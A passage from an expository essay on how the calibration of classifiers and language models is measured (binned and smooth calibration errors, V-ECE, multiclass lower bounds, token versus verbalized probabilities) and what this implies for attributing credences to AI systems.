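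Without debiasing, the number of cases needed for a good estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that with debiasing it grows only with the square root of the number of bins. They compared both estimates from small CIFAR-10 samples with the error on 7,000 images, and the debiased estimates were much closer, especially with 100 bins per class or few images. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins was better than ECE-sweep for perfectly calibrated models, but ECE-sweep had about 30% less bias on average for models with realistic calibration errors.

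Debiasing removes only the noise, so it can't reveal errors that cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest rounding the model's outputs to a limited number of values after recalibration. All the cases in a bin then have the same probability, so no differences are left to cancel. The drawback for attributing credences is that this measures the error of the rounded probabilities, which may differ from those the network computed.

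An estimate also needs a margin of error. Researchers usually get one with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random cases from the test set with replacement and measuring how much the estimate varies. Kumar and colleagues did this for VGG16. But in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2026), Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially when the error is small.

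Their own method subtracts the probability from the outcome, 1 or 0, for each case, then multiplies the differences for every pair of two different cases in the bin. Because the cases are independent, the average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the squared average gap in the bin. The ordinary estimate is inflated because it also includes each case's difference multiplied by itself. For a single bin with one confidence, this method gives the same result as the debiased formula.

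A confidence interval for expected calibration error is hard to construct because the estimate behaves differently for calibrated and miscalibrated models. It converges faster as the test set grows if the true error is zero. Sun and colleagues derive its behavior in both cases and include zero in the interval only if the estimate is small enough to fit the calibrated case. The interval's coverage approaches the intended level as the test set grows, provided that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, the model's confidences cover the whole possible range, and the number of examples in every bin keeps growing. A model that uses only a few round numbers, such as 0.8 and 0.9, violates the condition on the range.

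Sun and colleagues suggest that if the interval includes zero, a company can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the available data. This is true, but with a small test of, say, 400 questions, the interval will often include zero even when the model's confidence is off by several points. The upper end of the interval is more informative because it gives the largest error consistent with the data.

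### When a tiny change makes a large difference

The true calibration error has its own flaw, which more data would not fix. A tiny change in the forecasts can change it a lot. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common inputs, a and b. The event never happens for a and always happens for b. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens in half of the cases with that forecast. If the forecast for a falls to 0.499 and the forecast for b rises to 0.501, the cases split into two groups, with frequencies of 0 and 1. The gap between forecast and frequency is then 0.499 in both groups, so changing each forecast by 0.001 raises the true error from 0 to 0.499.

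Binning does not reliably solve the problem. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and ECE is 0. With an even number, a bin boundary at 0.5 separates the forecasts and ECE is 0.499.

What does this mean for credences? Imagine two people, one with a credence of 0.5 in both events and the other with credences of 0.499 and 0.501. They would accept and refuse the same bets unless the price was within a thousandth of 0.50. An interpretationist has almost no reason to treat them as different. Yet one is perfectly calibrated and the other has a very large calibration error. If calibration is supposed to be evidence about credences, it should not depend on a difference that plays practically no part in what anyone does. (No author cited here draws this conclusion about credences.)

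The tiny difference contains valuable information, because someone who noticed that "0.501" always comes true could win every bet. Hu and Wu's lower bound on the loss from miscalibration confirms this, since correcting an average gap of 0.499 is worth at least 0.499², or about 0.25, to someone with suitable payoffs. But this person would be using the forecasts as a code for something other than a degree of belief. If a program can tell the two inputs apart perfectly and still gives 0.501, a mentalist might say that it has the information somewhere, but calling it 50.1% sure describes that poorly. The true error is good for detecting unused information, but a measure that changes only slightly when the forecasts change slightly is better for judging whether credences of about one half fit the facts.

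It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when there are finitely many possible inputs, the true error can jump only for models that give exactly the same probability to two or more inputs. A model with randomly chosen probabilities would have zero chance of such a tie. With infinitely many inputs, jumps can occur without ties. The paper also compares ordinary binned ECE with a continuous version, which adds random noise to the model's scores before measuring the error. The two were nearly identical for various classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

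These experiments are reassuring about image classifiers, whose outputs vary continuously, but less so about forecasters who round. When someone says "50%" about many different questions, those forecasts are tied, so small adjustments to them could change the true error a lot.

### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose to measure how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. If f(x) is the forecast for input x, the distance from calibration is the smallest possible average of

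|f(x) − g(x)|

over all perfectly calibrated models g. The model with forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 is at a distance of at most 0.001, because we can move both forecasts back to 0.5. As *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out, moving a model's forecasts by ε changes this distance by at most ε, so it cannot jump.

The distance is never larger than the true calibration error, because replacing every forecast with the actual frequency in its group produces a calibrated model, and the average change is the true error. A small true error therefore guarantees a small distance, but not the other way round.

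The distance from calibration depends on which inputs received which forecasts, but a calibration test usually has only the forecasts and the outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues prove that no measure based on these alone can always distinguish a distance from its square. Ignoring constant factors, a measured value of 0.01 could mean a distance of 0.01 or 0.1.

One measure that is as good as this limit allows is the smooth calibration error. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) defines it as the largest possible average of

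σ(p) × (p − y)

where p is the forecast, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and σ is a function that never changes by more than its input does. We can think of a gambler who sells tickets on the event at the forecast price, so that she receives p and pays out y. She sells σ(p) tickets, and a negative number means that she buys. If she could choose any number between −1 and 1 for each forecast, she would sell where the forecast is too high and buy where it is too low, and her average gain would equal the true calibration error. The smoothness condition stops her from selling one ticket at 0.499 and buying one at 0.501. She has to treat similar forecasts similarly, so she can gain very little from the difference between them.

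The table compares the measures on two examples, with unlimited data. In one, the forecasts are 0.49 for an impossible event and 0.51 for a certain one. The other is the bin with confidences of 0.81 and 0.89. (The values follow from the definitions.)

| Measure | Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 | Confidences of 0.81 and 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.49 | 0 |
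| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 0 | 0.10 |
| Distance from calibration | at most 0.01 | at most 0.04 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.005 | 0.004 |

Changing from 10 bins to 15 changes which example looks worse. The smooth error is stable but hard to interpret, because it is only 0.004 for a model whose confidences are all off by ten percentage points. Such a value is not comparable with an ECE from another paper.

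A related measure, smooth ECE, replaces the bins with a weighted average of neighbouring cases and sets the width of the averaging automatically. Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced it in 2023, along with a diagram that shows accuracy as a smooth curve. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that the diagram does not show sharpness, so readers cannot easily see what a recalibration method has lost in exchange for better calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) draws such curves for language models, but with a fixed smoothing width of 0.05, which blurs differences between confidences closer together than that.

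Błasiok and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to keep using bins shift all the boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the result. Apart from sampling noise, the sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. The added width is considerable: with 15 bins, it is 1/15, or about 0.067. Using more bins would reduce it but increase the noise.

A small distance also guarantees less about choices than a small true error does. The forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 are within 0.01 of being calibrated, but someone with the right payoffs would gain about 0.24 from correcting them. Hu and Wu's guarantees depend on the true error, so they don't carry over to the distance unless people round the forecasts before acting on them, as Bairaktari and colleagues suggest.

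### Estimating the error on held-out cases

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, return to the true calibration error and estimate it without bins. They divide the test set into five parts and use four of them to learn a correction of the model's probabilities. On the fifth part, they check whether the correction goes in the right direction, and then repeat the procedure so that each part is held out once. For yes/no forecasts and the average absolute gap, the estimate is the average over the held-out cases of

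s × (y − p)

where s is 1 if the correction raises the forecast p, −1 if it lowers it, and 0 if it leaves it unchanged.

This is again a gambler's gain, except that she now buys when s is 1. She has to decide from other cases, before she sees the outcome. If she always picks the right side, her average gain is the true calibration error, and if she sometimes picks the wrong one, she gains less. If the model is perfectly calibrated, her average gain is zero whichever side she picks. The estimate is therefore never above the true error on average, although it can be in a particular sample.

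Berta and colleagues explain ordinary ECE in terms of the same gambler, with two differences. She must take the same side for every case in a bin, which hides errors that cancel out. She also chooses that side after seeing the outcomes, which lets her profit from noise.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data. To know the true error, they fitted another model to the real outcomes, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new outcomes from them. On the multiclass classifiers, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators. For the average absolute gap in binary forecasts, the default V-ECE was about as accurate as ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, and a variant with a simpler correction was slightly more accurate.

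The estimators differed more in the direction of their errors than in the size. Most of those fitted and tested on the same cases overestimated calibration error in 69% to 98% of the samples, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. The default V-ECE estimate was typically 84% of the true calibration error for yes/no forecasts and 72% for forecasts with more classes.

These results have limits, some of which Berta and colleagues state. The "true" probabilities come from a fitted model, which may misrepresent how real classifiers err. Many of the yes/no classifiers were almost calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the comparison provides little evidence about badly calibrated models. Estimators that reuse the test cases also did better than V-ECE at ranking the eight yes/no classifiers for each dataset by calibration.

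V-ECE is most useful for showing that a model is miscalibrated, because a value well above zero is hard to explain by noise. A value close to zero can mean that the model is calibrated or that the correction missed a real pattern, perhaps because the test was too small to learn it. Claiming that a model is calibrated requires an upper bound on its error, which a method that tends to underestimate the error cannot provide. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting.

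## Can calibration of the full distribution be tested?

Attributing a whole credence function to a model requires full-distribution calibration, which compares a vector of probabilities with a vector of frequencies. The estimates described so far work best for one probability at a time, such as the confidence. With several classes, the number of possible vectors soon exceeds the number of cases in an ordinary test set.

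### Counting the vectors

Suppose a model rounds its probabilities to multiples of 0.1. Each output is then a way of dividing ten units of 0.1 among K classes, and the number of ways is

(K + 9)! / (10! × (K − 1)!)

This gives 66 vectors for three classes, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. To learn how often each class occurs at a given vector, we need a sample of cases with that vector, and even 100 cases would leave some noise.

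A test for whether a model is miscalibrated at all can use less data, because it can combine weak evidence from many vectors. The last column of the table estimates how many cases such a test needs to detect miscalibration 80% of the time while wrongly flagging 5% of calibrated models. The estimate assumes that every vector gives 0.1 too much to one class and 0.1 too little to another, as in the example with the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

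| Classes | Vectors | Cases for 100 per vector | Cases to detect the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 6,600 | 600 |
| 4 | 286 | 28,600 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 9.2 million | 21,000 |
| 100 | 43 trillion | 4,300 trillion | 360 million |

The last column is a rough calculation for the debiased squared error. It does not come from a published source and assumes that all vectors are equally common. Only pairs of cases with the same vector provide evidence here. With N vectors, a sample of n cases contains about n²/(2N) such pairs, so the required sample size grows with the square root of N.

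Real classifiers output some vectors much more often than others. ResNet-50 was more than 90% confident about most of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, and only 100 of the 92,378 vectors have a top probability of 0.9 or 1. The remaining 800 or so pictures would be spread over the other 92,278 vectors. So we could test the full distribution where the network is almost certain, but hardly at all where it divides its probability among several classes.

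A fixed step of 0.1 also becomes too coarse as the number of classes grows. A model with 100 classes might give each of them 0.01, and rounding down to multiples of 0.1 would turn the whole vector into zeros. In *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) round every probability down and prove that the number of resulting groups grows only polynomially with the number of classes if the step stays the same. If the step instead shrinks to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the number of vectors almost quadruples with each added class, from 92,378 for ten classes to about 69 billion for twenty.

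### The exponential lower bound

Gopalan and colleagues prove that no method of testing avoids this growth. They consider tests that accept every perfectly calibrated model with a probability of at least 2/3, and reject every model whose distance from calibration, now added up over all classes, is at least α, also with a probability of at least 2/3. If the number of classes K is large enough, any such test needs a sample of size

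n ≥ (c/α)^((K−1)/2)

where c is a constant. For any α below c, each additional class multiplies the required sample by the same factor. The theorem does not specify c or the number of classes from which it applies, so it gives no figure for a problem with, say, ten classes.

The proof compares two populations of cases that use the same large collection of equally common vectors. In the calibrated population, the true class is drawn afresh from the vector's probabilities each time the vector appears. In the rigged population, each vector has one fixed class, drawn once from those same probabilities. If the vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gets class 2, then class 2 is true every time this vector appears, so its probability should be 1 rather than 0.3.

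Nobody can tell the populations apart until a vector appears twice, because the first outcome for each vector has the same distribution in both. The number of cases this takes follows from the same calculation as the birthday problem, in which a shared birthday becomes more likely than not with 23 people. With 92,378 equally common vectors, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 360 cases, and with 43 trillion, after almost 8 million.

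The vectors also have to be far enough apart. Otherwise, small changes could merge neighbouring vectors and make the rigged population calibrated, as with the forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501. Gopalan and colleagues show that exponentially many vectors can be this far apart, and the square root of an exponential number is still exponential.

This rules out a test that works for every population, but many particular populations are easier. The model with the six orderings uses only six vectors, so about 200 cases would usually reveal its errors. If a model is overconfident to a similar degree everywhere, a test for overconfidence can detect it with a modest sample, however many classes there are. (Both points are inferences.) The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from building a calibrated model. Gopalan and colleagues point out that a program that always gives the overall frequencies of the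 classes is calibrated, but that doesn't help someone assess a particular model.

### Comparing cases with similar vectors

Exact repeats are rare, so one way to get more evidence is to compare cases whose vectors are merely similar. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, do this with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. In its simplest form, their method computes for each pair of cases

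k(v, v′) × Σ_j (y_j − v_j)(y′_j − v′_j)

where v and v′ are the two forecasts, y_j is 1 if class j is true in the first case and 0 otherwise, and y′_j is the same for the second case. The similarity k(v, v′) could be 1 for identical vectors and fall towards 0 as they move apart.

For a calibrated model, the average over all pairs of different cases is zero apart from noise. If similar forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction, the products tend to be positive. Sun and colleagues' debiased estimate works the same way, except that two vectors count as fully similar if they are in the same bin and as not similar at all otherwise.

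Widmann and colleagues prove that for some kernels, including the common Gaussian one, the true value of this measure is zero only if the model has full-distribution calibration. Their estimators have no bias and need no bins. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the proof is about the whole population and the lower bound is about samples. In the rigged population, the errors at neighbouring vectors point in unrelated directions, so comparing neighbours adds mostly noise. The method works well only if errors change gradually from one vector to the next. (This explanation is an inference.)

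The number is also hard to interpret. Widmann and colleagues say that calibration errors in general have no meaningful unit or scale, and they prefer to report a p-value, the probability that a calibrated model would produce an estimate at least as large. They derive upper bounds on the p-value that hold for any model and any population, but warn that these are usually loose. If we apply their formula to 1,000 cases with a similarity of at most 1, for example, one of the bounds falls below 5% only if the estimate is at least 0.024. A model that always gave class 1 a probability 0.1 too high and class 2 a probability 0.1 too low would have a true value of at most 0.02, so it would usually pass a test based on this bound. Because the bounds are usually loose, they also derive approximate p-values.

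Density-based estimators use similarity to produce an error that is easier to interpret. In *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) estimate the class frequencies at each probability vector by averaging the outcomes of the other cases, giving more weight to those with similar vectors. They then measure how far these frequencies are from the stated probabilities. The estimated error approaches the true error as the sample size n grows, and its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

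That guarantee applies to large samples. With many classes, few cases have similar vectors, so the estimator has to average over dissimilar cases or rely on very few outcomes. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that full-distribution calibration becomes substantially harder to estimate as the number of classes grows, and that the results then depend strongly on how well the kernel performs. Berta and colleagues tested an earlier estimator of this type on problems with 3 to 26 classes and 915 to 10,177 cases, and it overestimated the error in 99% of the samples.

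### Scoring a correction

Another approach is to ask how much a correction would improve the model's score. A proper score rewards honest probabilities, like the payment scheme for people's credences. One example is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. For such a score, Berta and colleagues use the identity

calibration error = average score of the model − average score after the best possible correction

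The correction can be any function that turns one probability vector into another. V-ECE estimates the difference with a correction learned from other cases, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true error.

How much of the error the estimate misses depends on the correction. On the problems with several classes, V-ECE typically recovered only 30% of the average squared distance between probabilities and frequencies, and two simpler corrections typically recovered between 4% and 14%. V-ECE recovered a much larger share of the average absolute gap, because for that measure the correction only has to move each probability in the right direction, not by the right amount.

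This approach assumes that a learning algorithm can find the pattern in the errors, rather than that the errors change gradually. Its assumption fails in the rigged population, where the algorithm could learn nothing useful about a vector it had never seen.

### Testing a weaker condition

Instead of assuming something about the errors, we can test less than full-distribution calibration.

Sun and colleagues test the probabilities of the k highest-ranked classes, for any k from one to the total number of classes. Their confidence intervals for the size of the error require k to be less than 4, even if the errors change gradually. The bins must be narrow enough that errors inside them hardly cancel, but wide enough to contain several cases, and with four or more ranks no bin width meets both requirements as the sample grows. Their test of whether the error is exactly zero does not have this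 restriction.

Sun and colleagues call the case in which k covers all the classes full calibration, but their definition groups cases by the sorted probabilities, without the names of the classes. The model with the six orderings, which they do not discuss, therefore satisfies the definition for all three ranks even though all its outputs are wrong, because its errors cancel within each rank. A test by rank checks how good the model's first, second and third guesses are, not its credences about particular diseases.

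Bairaktari and Nguyen keep the names of the classes but give less weight to rare vectors. For each predicted vector and class, they multiply the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency by the share of cases with that vector. They raise these products to a power p, add them up, and take the p-th root. For p = 1, this is the usual weighted sum of gaps, and the number of cases needed can be exponential in the number of classes. For any larger p, they can recalibrate a model to within a given error using a number of cases that hardly depends on the number of classes.

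The saving comes from giving little weight to errors that are spread across many vectors. Suppose a model uses 1,000 equally common vectors, and each gives 0.1 too much to one class and 0.1 too little to another. Multiplying each of these errors by the vector's frequency, 0.001, gives 0.0001. The total error is 0.2 with p = 1 but about 0.0045 with p = 2, and it is 0.0001 if only the largest product counts. A small error for a larger p is therefore good evidence that common vectors are well calibrated, but weak evidence about a model that rarely gives the same vector twice.

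Projected smooth calibration, which Gopalan and colleagues propose, is the most ambitious of the weaker conditions. It extends the smooth calibration error, in which a gambler trades tickets on an event and has to treat similar forecasts similarly. She now trades tickets on every class. If she could base each trade on the whole vector in any smooth way, an exponential sample would again be necessary. Gopalan and colleagues therefore require her to reduce the vector to one number before each trade. For class i, she chooses weights a_i between −1 and 1, calculates the weighted sum a_i · v of the probabilities, and trades

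φ_i(a_i · v)

tickets, where φ_i is between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than its input does. The projected smooth calibration error is the largest average gain she can make.

If this error is small, the model's probabilities are nearly calibrated for every yes/no question about a group of classes. For example, the sum of its probabilities for "cat" and "dog" will be close to the forecasts of some perfectly calibrated forecaster for "cat or dog". The same holds for "cat or horse", but the forecaster may be different. Gopalan and colleagues stress that these forecasters need not combine into one calibrated model, so the guarantee applies to each yes/no credence separately, not to the credence function as a whole.

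Good calibration on every such question would not be enough for full-distribution calibration. The model with the six orderings, which has only three classes, is perfectly calibrated for every group of them. The gambler can still profit from it, because her trades on class 1 may depend on the probability of class 2 as well. Projected smooth calibration is thus stronger than its guarantee about groups. (This comparison is an inference.)

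Testing calibration of the full distribution takes k^O(1/α) cases and about as many computing steps, where k is the number of classes and α is the error to detect. For a fixed α this is polynomial in k, but halving α doubles the exponent in this bound, so testing is possible in principle but may be impractical for small errors. Gopalan and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, no test can run in time polynomial in both k and 1/α.

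### What a passed test is worth

The value of a passed test depends on the test's power, the probability that it flags a miscalibrated model. With the errors of 0.1 from the table and a test set of 1,000 cases, the test flags a miscalibrated model about 95% of the time when there are three classes, but only about 6% of the time when there are ten classes and equally common vectors. That is barely higher than the 5% rate at which it flags calibrated models by mistake.

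With three classes, 95% of calibrated models pass and about 5% of the miscalibrated ones do, so a pass multiplies the odds of calibration by about 19. With ten classes, the pass rates are 95% and 94%, and the odds hardly change. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be calibrated or miscalibrated in this way should still think so afterwards. A flag at the 5% level would also mean little, since calibrated models get one almost as often. (These are rough calculations under the same assumptions as the table.)

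Sun and colleagues tested the confidence of a program that distinguishes patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Their interval for the calibration error ran from 0 to 8.27 percentage points, which they took to suggest that the program was not miscalibrated. But the interval is also compatible with an error of eight points, which would matter for a diagnosis. The interval was this wide even though there were only two classes and the test covered only confidence.

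Passing a weak test of full-distribution calibration therefore gives little support to the claim that a model's credence function matches the facts. Narrower claims about the same model may have strong support. A yes/no question involves only one probability, and calibration on a partition into three or four answers can also be tested with a few thousand cases.

We can often get a small partition by merging classes. For example, a doctor might group ten possible diseases into D, E and everything else, and add up the program's probabilities for the last group. If the program's full distribution over the ten diseases is calibrated, its probabilities for these three groups are too, so a failure on the three groups shows that the full distribution isn't calibrated. Widmann and colleagues mention such groupings as a way to study particular aspects of a model. We should choose the grouping before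 seeing the data, because ten classes can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and a calibrated model would fail about 26 of the 511 tests at the 5% level by chance.

Passing the test on the small partition supports attributing to the program a credence function over D, E and "something else". It doesn't show how the program divides its probability among the eight diseases in the last group.

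## When a language model answers in words, which probabilities should be calibrated?

A diagnostic program has a fixed list of diseases, so we know which answers its probabilities are for. A language model can answer "Who directed *Fight Club*?" with any string of tokens, and many strings name the same person. Before testing the model's calibration, we have to choose one of several probabilities and decide which event it is the probability of.

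### One question, five probabilities

Researchers can get at least five different numbers from a language model about David Fincher and *Fight Club*. The values in this table are illustrative.

| Source of the number | Input | Value | Event it forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | "Who directed Fight Club?" | 0.55 for "David" | the text continues with "David" |
| Option letter | the same question with four directors, labelled A to D | 0.90 for "B" | the text continues with "B" |
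| Probability of "True" | "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" | 0.75 for "True" | the text continues with "True" |
| Share of sampled answers | the open question, asked 50 times | 0.82 name Fincher | the answer that follows names Fincher |
| Verbalized confidence | "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" | "95%" | Fincher directed *Fight Club* |

The first four numbers are probabilities of text, but researchers usually compare them with facts. They count "B" as correct if option B is the right director, not if some document continues with "B". The two events coincide if the text is an exam followed by its answer key. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* accepts next-token calibration as meaningful for multiple-choice and true/false questions, because a single token contains the entire answer. With an open question, the first token may contain only part of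 the answer, as when "David" begins "David Lynch", or none of it, as when a correct answer begins with "The director was", so the token's probability need not be the probability that the answer is correct.

The numbers also belong to different partitions. The option letter divides the probability among four directors, so replacing the three wrong ones with people who never made a film would probably raise the figure for Fincher. At most, 0.90 is a credence that Fincher directed the film given that one of the four did. "True" competes only with "False", while the share of sampled answers competes with every name the model might produce. Even if all five numbers were well calibrated, they would not have to agree. (This comparison is an inference from how each method works.)

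Only the verbalized confidence is explicitly about the film, and the event it refers to depends on how we word the request. We can ask how likely it is that Fincher directed the film, which is a question about Fincher, or how likely the model's answer is to be right, which is a question about the answer. Confidence calibration is the right test for the second question.

### Text and truth

A next-token probability is a forecast of text. If 30% of the documents that discuss a question repeat the same mistake, a perfect forecaster of those documents gives the mistake a probability of 30%, even though it is certainly false.

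*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses the example of a coin that lands on heads 60% of the time to distinguish three things a model's probabilities could be about.

- A model of text should give "heads" the probability with which people write it. This could be well above 60%, since writers may favour the word for reasons that have nothing to do with the coin.
- A model that tries to guess the next toss should always answer "heads". It is then right 60% of the time, whereas a model that answers "heads" in 60% of its samples is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.
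- A model of the coin should give heads 60%.

The same output cannot serve all three purposes. Wagner and Abend argue that people overlook this when they read token probabilities as probabilities of events. They argue that such a reading would be justified only if the training text reported events faithfully and in proportion, which it usually doesn't. For example, writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow, and Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green.

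The difference between guessing and estimating also affects calibration. Developers first train a base model to predict text, and many then train it further by rewarding good answers. Each reward is for a single answer, so the model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the best one, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original probabilities. In the coin example, a model that had learned to give the best answer would always answer "heads". It would be badly calibrated, because its sampled share would be 100% but it would be right only 60% of the time.

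Wagner and Abend conclude that, unless developers train a separate estimator, the sound way to get the probability of an event is to have the model report it in its output. This makes clear what the number refers to, but it doesn't make the number accurate or show that it reflects a credence. Keeling and Street point out that a reported confidence is sampled text. If a model could have reported 70%, 90% or 95%, the figure we see depends on chance in sampling, so a single report cannot directly reveal the model's credence. They think many reports clustered around 95% might reveal it indirectly, but that evidence would again come from a distribution over text.

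### Three bridges from tokens to credences

Someone who prefers to use token probabilities needs a rule for turning them into a credence. Keeling and Street consider three such rules, which they call bridge principles, and reject them all. To compare the rules, suppose that after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" a model gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
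| "yes", "sure", "absolutely" | 0.10 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.10 |
| "probably" | 0.12 |
| irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle" | 0.08 |

According to the simple bridge principle, the model's credence is the probability of "Yes", which is 0.60. The principle fails because the model can also affirm the proposition with other tokens, and there is no reason to single out one of them.

The additive principle adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, which gives 0.70. The same rule gives 0.10 for the denial, so the two add up to only 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is on tokens that neither affirm nor deny.

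The normalised principle therefore ignores those tokens and divides the affirmative probability by the total for affirmations and denials:

credence = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) = 0.875

Keeling and Street object that this also ignores "probably". "Triangle" was left out because it expresses no attitude to the proposition, but "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely" each express one. Including them raises a new difficulty, because "probably" itself indicates a degree of confidence, and its probability of 0.12 is a second number on a different scale. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a probability for "Yes" with a probability for "probably" into a single credence.

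They also raise a problem for every rule of this type. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although both ask about the same proposition, so a rule that uses only one wording is arbitrary. Longer answers make the problem worse because there is no limit to the number of strings that affirm a proposition.

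### A defence of the ratio

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend almost the same ratio. They collect all the sequences of tokens that assent to a proposition p, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and all those that dissent from it. If as(p) and ds(p) are the total probabilities of these two sets after the question "Is it the case that p?", the model's credence is

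cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

In practice they would accept an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no". They leave the question open instead of forcing the model to choose between the two words, because the definition should apply to any model without changing the model or its input.

They exclude hedged answers. A model that answers "I am certain that p" should have a high credence in p, and we can test whether it does only if the definition of credence leaves hedges out. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as two claims, p and a comment on the model's own state, and counting only the first as assent.

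This reply works well for "I am quite sure that p", which asserts p, but less well for "probably", which asserts neither p nor its negation. Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.02, "Probably" with probability 0.98, and never "No". The ratio gives it a credence of 1, although nearly all of its answers express doubt. This counterexample is an inference from the formula. The ratio is most plausible for models that rarely hedge.

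Hofweber and colleagues limit their definition to "revealed belief", belief as shown in answers to questions, so it does not apply to models that can lie. They also don't require the credences in p and its negation to add up to 1, because they regard that as a standard of rationality, which a model could violate and still have credences.

### Temperature and sampling

The user's settings can change the probability of an answer without changing the network. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the softmax formula makes their probabilities at temperature T proportional to 0.6^(1/T) and 0.4^(1/T). The leading answer has a probability of 0.69 at T = 0.5 and 0.55 at T = 2.

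A second setting, top-p sampling, limits the draw to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their total probability to exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first answer would remain, so the model would give it every time. Top-k sampling similarly limits the draw to a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

Keeling and Street argue that a credence should belong to the model, so it cannot depend on the sampling settings a user chooses. They propose sampling at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and excluding no tokens, so that the samples follow the distribution the model learned. But they think this only removes a distortion. We would still need a reason to believe that the shares of sampled answers reflect credences.

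Choosing the temperature at which the model is best calibrated would not provide that reason, because it is another way of adjusting the outputs to fit the frequencies. (Keeling and Street do not discuss this option.)

### Grouping answers by meaning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* starts from the distribution over whole answers. A function B takes a question x and an answer string z and assigns the string to one of K classes. If B groups strings by meaning, "David Fincher", "It was Fincher" and "The director was David Fincher" all go into one class. The probability of class k is the total probability of its strings:

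π_x(k) = Σ p(z | x), over all strings z with B(x, z) = k

This turns the language model into an ordinary classifier, with π_x as its vector of probabilities. Its answer is the class k* with the highest probability, and its confidence is π_x(k*). If y is the reference answer from the dataset, the model is confidence calibrated for B when

P(B(x, y) = k* | π_x(k*) = q) = q, for every q

Researchers cannot add up the probabilities of all possible strings, so they sample many answers and use the share in each class.

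Hedged answers are also hard to classify. Wagner and Abend ask which class a string like "probably heads" should belong to. In the semantic calibration experiment, the researchers avoid this question by instructing a second language model to extract only the core answer. "Probably Fincher" would then presumably count as "Fincher", and the doubt would be lost from the data.

### The grouping decides what is tested

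A model can be calibrated for one grouping of answers and not for another. Suppose there are two large sets of questions about where people were born, and for each question a model divides its samples among three cities, two of them in the same country. The table gives the model's shares and the frequencies of the true answers in each set.

| Answer | Share of samples | True answer, set 1 | True answer, set 2 |
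|---|---|---|---|
| Leading city | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another city in that country | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A city abroad | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If B groups answers by city, the confidence is 0.5. The leading city is right 50% of the time in the first set, so the model is perfectly calibrated there, but only 30% of the time in the second. If B groups answers by country, the confidence is 0.8. The leading country is right 60% of the time in the first set and 80% in the second, so now the model is calibrated only in the second. (The example is an addition, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also states that calibration can hold for some groupings and not for others.)

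The first grouping tests credences like "she was born in Lyon" and the second tests credences like "she was born in France", so a good result for one is not evidence about the other. A grouping can also be too coarse to test anything. If B put every string into one class, the confidence would always be 1 and the answer would always be right.

Even a careful experiment involves such decisions when it groups answers. The researchers' instructions reduce "Seattle, Washington" to "Seattle", and for trivia questions a language model judges whether two answers mean the same thing. If the judge merges answers that a philosopher would keep apart, the test is about a vaguer proposition than the one the philosopher means.

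### How training could produce semantic calibration

Base models learn only to predict text, so it is not obvious why their probabilities for the meanings of answers should be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes an explanation based on the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual text.

Suppose that a model has a confidence of 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The part of the loss that depends on whether the answer is in the leading class averages

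−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

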